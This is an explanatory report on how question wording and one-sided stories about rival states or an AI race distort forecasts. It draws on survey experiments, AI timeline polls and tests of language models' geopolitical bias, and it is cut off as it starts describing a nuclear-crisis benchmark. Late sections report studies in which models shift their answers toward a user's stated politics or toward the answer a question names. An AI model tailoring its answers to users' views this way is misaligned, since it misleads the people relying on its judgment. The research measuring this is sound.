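The theory assumes that listing the ways an event could happen usually increases the event's support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. The invented figures below illustrate this for an attack by Sudland.

| Wording | Support for an attack | Support for no attack | Judged probability of attack |
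|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" or "no attack" | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Attack spelled out: a landing, a missile strike or a border clash that escalates | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| No attack spelled out: talks succeed, money runs out or the exercise simply ends | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Both spelled out | 3 | 12 | 20% |

Tversky and Koehler confirmed in experiments that people judge a hypothesis more likely when it is spelled out in detail, and less likely when the alternative is. A briefing that describes four routes to war but says only "continued peace" for the alternative will therefore tend to raise forecasts of war, even if every route is realistic.

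The theory also predicts that when people judge three or more exclusive outcomes one at a time, their answers will add up to more than 100%. They compare each outcome with a vague "anything else", which gets too little support. This may partly explain why the British analysts in the tribe experiment gave four probabilities whose total averaged 177%. Evidence that fits several outcomes increases the excess. Troops on a border fit an attack, a blockade and a bluff, so a report of troops could raise all three estimates.

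When there are only two outcomes, the formula implies that their probabilities add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the two probabilities sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. The formula therefore predicts the direction of an effect better than its size.

Spelling out possibilities can also improve a forecast, since people overlook some of them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI forecasters break questions into smaller ones before answering. The forecasters' Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But a question that spells out only one side can skew the forecast.

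### How the categories divide the outcomes

Forecasters who know little about a subject tend to start by spreading probability evenly over the listed answers, and then adjust too little. Suppose a forecaster believes that war has a 10% chance, but moves only halfway from the even split towards that belief. If the answers are "war" and "no war", the forecaster starts at 50% for war and ends at 30%. If they are "war", "blockade", "stalemate" and "treaty", the forecaster starts at 25% and ends at 17.5%. Dividing "no war" into three answers nearly halves the forecast, although it adds no information about how likely war is.

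Offering set ranges as answers can greatly change even ordinary economic forecasts. *Framing effects in inflation expectation surveys*, a 2026 field experiment in New Zealand, randomly assigned 800 people either to choose from set ranges for inflation over the next year or to write in their own figure. Those who wrote in a figure expected inflation to be 2.90 percentage points higher on average than those who chose a range. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had switched from ranges to open questions in 2022, so anyone comparing its household surveys from before and after that year could mistake the effect of the new format for a change in expectations.

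An AI survey shows how hard it is to choose fair categories. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of AI experts three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no "none of these" option. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the scenarios left no room for stagnation and could pull answers towards faster progress.

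Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the survey, replied that respondents were choosing the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so that part of the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious. But the effect of the categories is still unknown, because measuring it would require giving another group different categories.

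The same question was easy to misreport. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. An expected share of votes can differ widely from a probability. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it did not, should expect "rapid" to get 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the votes.

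### Asking when AI will match people

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tested the wording of their own questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and their figures are still the latest from this series of surveys.

Researchers used two wordings to ask survey respondents when AI would reach various milestones. Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and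 more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast gave this a 50% chance within 34 years (by 2057) among people who received fixed years, but within 17 years (by about 2040) among those who received fixed probabilities.

The same difference appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts (2017), which runs the surveys, also found it among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One possible reason is that people take a list ending at 50 years as a sign that 50 years is a sensible time to wait.

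A second comparison produced a larger gap. A separate group of respondents gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so the two dates should be close.

| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
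|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes the forecast date by about five times as much.

Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the wording alone. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they answered the question about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in the survey's preprint that some people may have thought of physical work only when they read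 "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

The survey also allows a third estimate, because respondents judged how much of the way to human level their own field had come since they joined it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. A writer can therefore make AI sound imminent or remote by choosing among figures in the same paper. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead, and gives 2048 to 2103 as the most likely period for full automation to become feasible.

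More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but they come from different people and use a different definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% of whom expected it by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports a median of 2030, but defines the milestone as AI outperforming humans at every cognitive task, which excludes jobs such as plumbing and surgery. Some of the difference from 2047 must reflect two years of rapid progress, but we can't tell how much.

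### Which wording is more accurate

Grace and colleagues do not know whether fixed years or fixed probabilities give more accurate dates, so they weight both equally. There is better evidence about which form gives more consistent results. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates. One form required probabilities for fixed ranges, and the other required values for fixed probabilities. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Fixed probabilities are therefore better for identifying skilled forecasters, although some people found them confusing and gave values that fell when they should have risen. But consistent results can still be inaccurate, and the study didn't test dates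 for AI.

Researchers could eventually find out which form of question gives more accurate forecasts by comparing the forecast dates with the dates on which AI reaches each milestone. Milestones that AI reaches early can be scored first, so early results will favour the form with earlier dates, even if it proves less accurate over the whole list. A fair comparison therefore has to include the milestones that are late.

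### Percentages and odds

For very small risks, the answer format can matter more than anything else in the question. Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a survey of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, that the institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Bouchard reports that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. When the answer took the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

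Someone answering in percentages may feel that 1% is close to the bottom of the scale, while "1 in a million" is a familiar phrase for something very unlikely. But the version that used odds also gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, so it changed two things at once. A cleaner test would have four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

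The result casts doubt on the tournament's estimates, in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of its employees expected a smaller effect among these participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. Until somebody runs the test on experts, any estimate of a few per cent for a rare catastrophe should be reported with the question format that produced it.

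### When every question assumes the frame

An editor could find all the faults described so far by reading each question on its own. But a set of questions can be slanted even if each one is clear, answerable and neutral in tone.

The question "Who will lead in AI in 2030, the United States or China?" presupposes that the two countries are competing on one scale and that one of them will be ahead. Suppose a forecaster sees a 35% chance of a clear American lead, a 25% chance of a clear Chinese lead and a 40% chance that different measures point to different countries. With only two answers available, the forecaster has to ignore the last possibility and give the United States 35/60, or 58%. Readers see a close race, and the forecaster has no way to tell them that the most likely of the three outcomes is no single leader.

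Questions about a rival can also favour one story when they all concern one kind of behaviour. On one forecaster's page of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, both questions about what Russia itself will do ask whether it will invade its neighbours before April 2027. The page lists only the questions that person chose to answer, so the site may well have asked about other Russian conduct. The consensus probabilities were low, between 1% and 5% for each of seven countries, so asking about invasion doesn't have to lead forecasters to expect one. Still, someone who read only this list would learn nothing about whether Russia might reduce its forces or sign an agreement. They might also add the seven figures and get 18%, though according to support theory, a single question about an invasion of any of the seven would probably have produced a lower number.

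News coverage can introduce such a slant without anyone intending it. Bosse and colleagues built an AI system that writes forecasting questions, mostly from recent news articles. Of the 1,499 questions it kept, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 were about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. This set would test forecasters on Iran mostly through questions about its nuclear programme, though other questions may have mentioned the country.

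The system checks whether each question is clear, whether it can be settled and whether better research would improve the forecast. About 96% of its questions meet the standard for clarity. It also searches the web to avoid questions based on false assumptions, such as whether a space mission will launch this year when the organisers have already postponed it. A question's framing is much harder to check, because no web page can settle whether there is a race. The best check is to ask which answer would surprise someone who believes the story, and to add another question to the set if no answer would.

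### A checklist, and one question rewritten

Before sending out a question about a rival, its writer can check the following:

1. Remove motives and causes unless the forecast is about them. If it is, ask about the event first and the cause separately.
2. If the text describes ways the event could happen, describe ways it could fail to happen in similar detail.
3. Offer "none of these" where it is possible, and try a second set of categories on another group.
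4. For dates, give half the forecasters fixed years and half fixed probabilities, and publish both results before averaging them.
5. Keep the definition next to the number, especially for terms such as "human-level AI".
6. For rare events, collect both percentages and odds, with the same examples or none.
7. Ask someone who believes a different explanation to write as many questions as you do.

Randomised tests that swap the country's name can reveal a further bias, and the wording of prompts matters for AI forecasters too.

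This question fails several of these checks: "How likely is it that Sudland's drive for the strait will lead it to attack Norland by 2028?" A better version is: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the armed forces of either Sudland or Norland kill a member of the other's armed forces? If so, whose forces will do so first?" Two more questions accompany it: "Will the two governments sign an agreement in 2027 that limits either navy?" and "Will Sudland's naval budget be smaller for 2028 than for 2027?"

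| Original | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sudland's drive for the strait" | Removed | It states the frame as a fact, and judges could rarely establish the motive for an attack |
| "will lead it to" | Removed | Adding a cause makes the event narrower but can make it seem likelier |
| "attack" | "kill a member of the other's armed forces" | Forecasters no longer have to guess whether harassing a trawler counts |
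| Only Sudland can attack | Either country can, and a second part asks which acts first | Norland may start the fighting |
| "by 2028" | Two exact dates | Some readers would include 2028 and others would not |
| One question about war | Two more, about a treaty and a budget | Someone who thinks Sudland is frightened or short of money now has something to predict |

Splitting the main question in two also avoids a single list of answers, "Sudland first", "Norland first" and "no deaths", in which two of the three describe violence. Such a list might make violence seem more likely. However, under the new wording, the answer would be "no" if Sudland seized the strait without killing anyone. If Norland's government cares about that possibility, it needs a separate question.

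## Measuring the effect of a frame on human forecasters

Wording a question carefully cannot remove the influence of a story that forecasters already believe. Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments that come close to measuring how much such a story changes people's answers. Some changed the name of the country in a text, some asked people to take a rival's point of view, and at least one tested messages about a race in AI.

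These studies measure three different outcomes: policy preferences ("Norland should build more frigates"), beliefs about the rival ("Sudland has the better submarines"), and forecasts ("there is a 10% chance that Sudland's forces will fire on a Norland ship by 31 December"). One can change without the others. For example, someone who reads an alarming article may want more frigates as insurance but think an attack is no more likely than before.

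### The same act under another country's name

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American students to judge similar or identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union. His results, published in 1965, showed that the students judged the American acts more favourably. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) describes a repeat of the study with American and French-Canadian students, using some of Oskamp's statements and some newer ones. Both groups showed the double standard, and it was stronger among the Americans. Gender, education and party mostly made no significant difference.

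Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues ran a similar study of reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. They described a proposal for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons to pedestrians in California, changing only its stated source. When people heard that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% for unnamed analysts and 44% for Mikhail Gorbachev (Ross 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*).

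In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that their own government had written. Participants rated it lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it. In another of their studies, Jewish "hawks", but not Jewish "doves", thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side.

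Working in a group doesn't seem to make people less biased. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone to reactive devaluation and related biases as individuals were. More diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones. This is another reason to collect forecasts before any discussion.

### Why a shift does not prove an error

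Knowing which country proposed a plan gives people real information about it, so the drop from 90% to 44% may not be due to prejudice alone. Suppose people think that half of all possible arms deals would favour Moscow, and that Moscow is three times as likely to propose a deal that favours it as one that doesn't. They should then raise the probability that the plan favours Moscow from 50% to 75% when they learn that Gorbachev wrote it, even before reading it. Some of the people who turned against the plan may have reasoned this way.

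The same problem affects forecasts. A forecaster who reads about troops massing on a border should give a higher chance of invasion if the troops are Russian than if they are Canadian, because the two countries have different histories.

A researcher can deal with this in two ways. One is to match the base rates by choosing acts that both countries have performed about equally often. Suppose that American and Chinese ministries have each met 14 of their last 20 deadlines for publishing AI rules. Forecasters who give the Americans a 70% chance of meeting their next deadline and the Chinese a 50% chance would need a reason other than the base rates for the difference.

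The other way is to ask the same questions about both countries and wait for the outcomes. This takes many questions. Suppose forecasters give American promises an average chance of 60% and Chinese promises 40%, and 22 of 40 American promises and 20 of 40 Chinese ones are kept. The forecasts differ by 20 points and the outcomes by only five. That could reflect bias, but the forecasters may also have been right about the gap, because with 40 promises on each side, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 22 points.

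Using invented countries removes the problem, because forecasters know nothing about them, but it may also remove the effect the researcher wants to study. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated a range of political experiments with different amounts of detail. They found that naming real actors changed the results in some situations, and that extra background detail weakened the effects. A one-paragraph experiment may therefore exaggerate a story's effect on an analyst who has much more background information.

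### Taking the rival's point of view

Asking people to see the matter as the rival does is an obvious way to correct for a one-sided story that distorts judgment. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this with a survey experiment in China and the United States. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but it often made them favour escalation.

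The direction of the effect seems to depend on what people already believe about the adversary. An analyst in Norland who imagines the view from Sudland's capital may conclude that Sudland is frightened, or that it is confident and waiting for its chance, so Norland needs more ships. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which analyses survey and experimental data from the same two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Both results could be true, since support could fall on average while rising among people who already distrusted the rival. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns about the risks of relying on perspective-taking and empathy.

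Trying to understand other people's views does not mean getting them right, either. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) is one of the few studies to test this. About half of its 839 American participants explained why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The rest had to guess the ratings of people who were concerned about the issue. Those who also thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who did not were less likely than random guessers to fall within the range of real answers, although their wrong guesses were closer to it than random ones. Thinking about the other people's emotions first made no significant difference.

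Nobody in that study was an adversary or had any reason to deceive, so judging a rival state is presumably harder. If the pattern carries over to rival states, analysts who can't see why anyone would fear Norland's fleet will guess poorly at what Sudland fears, however hard they try.

### Three messages about an AI arms race

The best-known experiment on the AI race itself dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. As Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups read one further message:

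- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks message warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk, who thought competition over AI the likeliest cause of a third world war.
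- The common-humanity message repeated that warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a disaster but thought that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

People then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the weighted results, with average scores from −2 (everyone strongly disagrees) to 2 (everyone strongly agrees).

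| Message | Military AI: agree / disagree | Military AI: average score | Cooperation: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% / 14% | 0.61 | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 0.54 | 46% / 19% |
| War risks | 46% / 20% | 0.45 | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 0.60 | 51% / 15% |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement by 27%. This is the relative fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45, but it is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. The full answers in *Appendix B* of their report show that agreement fell by three percentage points and disagreement rose by six. In the *Executive summary*, they wrote more modestly that the message "slightly decreases" support.

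Even this result is less secure than it looks. The war-risks and common-humanity messages give the same warning and differ only in the quotation, yet only one of them clearly changed people's answers. Perhaps Musk's remark about a world war had the effect, rather than the general idea that races are dangerous. The difference could also be due to chance. Three messages and two policies make six comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test.

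The control group is a bigger problem for a forecaster. Its members had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measures only how a further message affects people who have already received the race frame. Measuring the effect of the frame itself would require a group that reads about AI in both countries without any mention of a race.

The answers do conflict with one part of the race frame, the tendency to treat arming and cooperating as alternatives. Many respondents favoured both, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. It was somewhat more negative, −0.12, among people who had read the war-risks message, according to *Appendix C*.

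### Polls about beating China

Recent polls show how much apparent support for the AI race depends on the question. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% chose at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers a similar question, put to 3,488 adults in June 2026 with answers in words instead of numbers. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too or not at all important to 22%. The two polls may well have found much the same opinion, since the Pew figure becomes 77% if it includes "somewhat important", but a writer could cite 72% and 43% as evidence that support had collapsed.

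Other polls force people to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. The firm that ran it had found in March 2025 that most voters wanted stricter rules and that most also wanted to keep the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll that a coalition of creative organisations paid for. These surveys are useful for predicting what voters will tolerate, but they do not measure a framing effect, because no comparison group answered without the trade-off.

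In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. The least popular proposal, to test the most powerful models for threats to national security, had 59% support. The most popular, with 78%, was a set of binding standards when the only alternative was no regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). This spread isn't purely due to wording, because the proposals also differed.

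The institute also offered an identically worded ban on local data centres against two different alternatives. The ban got 57% against data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% against data centres with safety requirements and other guardrails. This difference is also 19 points, but it is not evidence of a framing effect, because a person can consistently prefer a ban to the first alternative and prefer the second to a ban.

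Some of these surveys also asked about beliefs. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe had asked a random half of their respondents about each country and found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 46% rating American AI research as above average or the best in the world and 53% rating Chinese research that highly. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry comes from general views of China rather than from anything about AI. If so, a new message about AI may do little to change it.

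### How few studies measure forecasts

None of the experiments and polls described so far randomly assigned participants a story about a rival, asked them for probabilities of events that could be checked, and scored their answers. Very few studies measure forecasts as an outcome. Landau-Wells notes that researchers on threat perception seldom measure accuracy of any kind, partly because the right answer is often unclear even in hindsight.

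Zhang and Dafoe unintentionally came close to measuring how a frame affects forecasts. They asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on various AI problems, and the average answers ranged from 40% for preventing abusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems share human values. The question came straight after the arms-race messages, so someone with the raw data could check whether the messages changed the probabilities. No one could score the probabilities for accuracy, though, because the question doesn't set a date or say how to judge whether the two countries "can cooperate".

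The nearest thing to a study of forecasts is a pilot described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Experts on US-Chinese relations imagined that certain past events had gone differently, then gave probabilities for future events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Their assessments of China's intentions and capabilities changed little under these alternative histories, and even where they did change, the probabilities hardly moved. This suggests that changing someone's beliefs about a rival may not change their forecasts. But the pilot altered the historical facts rather than how they were presented, so it did not measure a framing effect either. Forecasts that barely change when the facts do may be well grounded, or they may come from a story so dominant that the facts hardly matter.

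### Designing the missing experiment

The experiment that would settle the matter is not complicated. Everyone receives the same dossier, a few pages of dated facts about AI in the United States and China, including model releases, spending, export rules and safety laws. Only the opening paragraph differs, and a computer assigns it at random:

1. The first group reads that the two countries are racing to build the most powerful AI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance.
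2. The second group reads that companies in both countries are competing for customers while each government tries to manage the consequences at home.
3. The third group reads a paragraph of the same length about how the dossier is organised.

Every fact in a paragraph must also be in the dossier. Everyone then gives probabilities for the same questions, all of which will resolve within a year. One might be "Will officials of the two governments hold a meeting in 2027 that both announce as being about AI?" Before the experiment starts, the researchers write down which answers the race frame favours. Questions about beliefs and policy come last, so that people don't adjust their forecasts to fit a policy they have just endorsed.

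This design avoids part of the problem with swapping country names, where both groups' answers could be correct. Every group here forecasts the same events from the same facts, so if the groups' averages differ by more than chance allows, at least one average must be wrong.

The participants should ideally include professional forecasters, but a test on the public would still be useful. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) analysed 162 pairs of experiments on political elites and ordinary people and found that scholars overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Professionals would need a guarantee of anonymity, because a forecast given under their own names may partly reflect what is safe to say. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals and found diverse views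 on China. But about a quarter reported professional pressure, and many of the people they studied described "groupthink" or "hawkflation".

### How many people it needs

The number of people depends on how small a shift the researchers want to detect and how widely people's answers vary. Suppose they accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). The standard formula is

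people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / shift² ≈ 15.7 × spread² / shift²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a two-sided significance level of 5% and power of 80%. The spread is the standard deviation of the answers. If the spread is 25 percentage points, detecting a shift of 5 points takes 15.7 × 25² / 5², or about 392 people per group.

| Shift to detect | Spread of 15 points | Spread of 25 points | Spread of 35 points |
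|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 883 | 2,453 | 4,808 |
| 3 points | 393 | 1,090 | 2,137 |
| 5 points | 141 | 392 | 769 |
| 10 points | 35 | 98 | 192 |

Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. The three groups above would need about 1,180 people in total to detect a 5-point difference between any two of them, and more if the researchers lowered the 5% significance threshold to account for making three comparisons.

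Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed. If each person answers k questions, and the correlation between one person's answers to different questions is r, the researchers can multiply the required group size by (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.28, so about 110 people per group would be enough. The result is an average over the ten questions, so the researchers have to score every question so that higher numbers match what the race frame predicts. Otherwise, opposite shifts will cancel out.

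Zhang and Dafoe's groups had about 500 people each, and the scores had a spread of about 1.07 points. By the same formula, they had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.19 points, slightly more than the 0.17 they found for the war-risks message. Scores were about 0.08 points lower with the nationalist message. A study of that size would usually miss a difference that small, so we can't conclude that the message had no effect.

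### How many questions it needs

A study with enough participants can show that a frame changes forecasts, but researchers need to compare the forecasts with outcomes to show that the frame makes them worse, and adding participants hardly helps with that. Suppose the race group gives a set of events an average chance of 60% and the control group gives 55%. The race group will have the better Brier score if more than 57.5% of the events happen, and the worse score if fewer do.

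The next table applies the same 5% and 80% standards to the difference in Brier scores, assuming that the questions are independent and that both groups give these averages every time.

| How often the events really happen | Race group's average disadvantage | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0275 | 22 |
| 40% | 0.0175 | 62 |
| 50% | 0.0075 | 349 |
| 57.5% | 0 | No number is enough |

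A couple of dozen questions will be enough to detect the frame's effect if it raises forecasts that were already much too high. The experiment would need hundreds if forecasts start only slightly too high and the frame raises them a little, and there may not be that many separate events to ask about in a year. Questions about AI policy are also seldom independent, since one summit or new export rule could decide several at once.

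The researchers could publish a provisional verdict sooner by comparing each group's average forecast with a base rate. If the two governments had announced official talks on AI in three of the past ten half-years, the base rate would be 30%, and a group that gave 60% for the next half-year would need evidence from the dossier to justify doubling it. The control group would also need evidence for its 55%, because its members have probably heard about the race outside the experiment.

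## Measuring the effect of a frame on AI forecasters and advisers

Testing a frame on people takes hundreds of volunteers, and each can read only one version of the text, because they would remember it when they read the other. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to test. Researchers can start a new conversation for each question, so that nothing carries over from the last one, and can ask the same question thousands of times. (Sixty-four answers from one model are still more like 64 readings from one thermometer than the views of 64 people.)

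Models also need such tests. If most texts about a rivalry in their training data tell one story, the models may repeat it. If all the analysts in an organisation consult the same model, they may come to share its frame, and averaging their forecasts would then remove little of the error.

### Separating a stance from a habit of agreeing

A model may agree with a statement only because it tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in only one element. One of its statements is that a formal American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the region than to undermine it. The paired statement swaps "preserve" and "undermine". If a model agrees with both, its answers reflect a general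 tendency to agree rather than a position on Taiwan.

Reversing a statement is a cleaner test than paraphrasing it. Two paraphrases can differ slightly in meaning, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out, so a model that answers them differently may not be making a mistake.

Guey and colleagues put seven pairs to 11 models in English and Mandarin, with 64 runs of each version, and collected 19,712 answers. They scored every answer from −2 (most favourable to China) to 2 (most favourable to the United States), whichever way round the statement was. The two scores for a pair then give two results:

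stance = (original score + reversed score) / 2

wording effect = (original score − reversed score) / 2

A model's stance is the part of its score that stays the same when the wording is reversed, while the wording effect changes sign. For Qwen3.6 Plus, a Chinese model, the published results imply average scores of −0.51 for one version and −0.95 for the other. Its stance is (−0.51 − 0.95) / 2 = −0.73, in China's favour, and the size of its wording effect is (−0.51 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.22. Mistral Small, a European model, scores about 0.27 and −0.18. Its wording effect is the same size as Qwen's, but its stance is about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

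However, the published averages seem to hide most of the wording effect. In four of the seven pairs, agreeing with the original statement favours the United States, and in the other three it favours China. A model that answered "agree" (1 point) to everything would have a wording effect of 1 in four pairs and −1 in three, which average only 0.14. Mistral's average answer was 1.22, on a scale where "strongly agree" is 2, whereas Qwen tended to disagree. The stances do not have this problem, but analysts who use this method should average the size of the wording effect across pairs, ignoring the signs.

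The five Chinese models had an average stance of −0.75 and the five American ones 0.12. After a correction for multiple tests, only four models, all Chinese, had a stance that clearly differed from zero. The gap between the two groups was widest on Taiwan, at 1.50 points, and narrowest on alternatives to the dollar, at 0.14. On American limits on China's access to advanced chips, the American models averaged 0.87 and the Chinese models 0.03. The study had only one model from most developers, so it can't separate a country's influence from that of a company's own choices.

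Language mattered about as much as origin. All 11 models gave answers more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Answers in Portuguese were only 0.12 points more favourable to China than those in English. One would expect this if models absorb the stories that dominate the texts in each language, but Guey and colleagues did not examine the training texts.

### How the user's own words change the answer

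Analysts can also introduce a frame without meaning to. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contested political topics, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. One test used pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models did so in 4.2%. Questions that contained a political assumption shifted answers more, by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for the terms alone. But those questions made different claims, so some difference in the answers was reasonable.

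When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers towards that user's side. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points. The study used single questions rather than long conversations. Even so, if an analyst repeatedly tells a model that Sudland is expansionist, its later forecasts may well reflect that belief.

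Wording also affects questions that have correct answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on cases from law, finance and medicine. In the multiple-choice version, the models were right 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70–90% when it named the correct answer and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. No model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. This is a harsh test because each case had more than 50 versions, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass on only about 6% of cases. The models were also small by current standards, but the result is a good reason not to rely on one wording.

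### Advice and choices in simulated crises

Some researchers ask models to recommend what a government should do. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, ran each prompt five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Some prompts included two extra sentences, one stating that the state's survival was in danger and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

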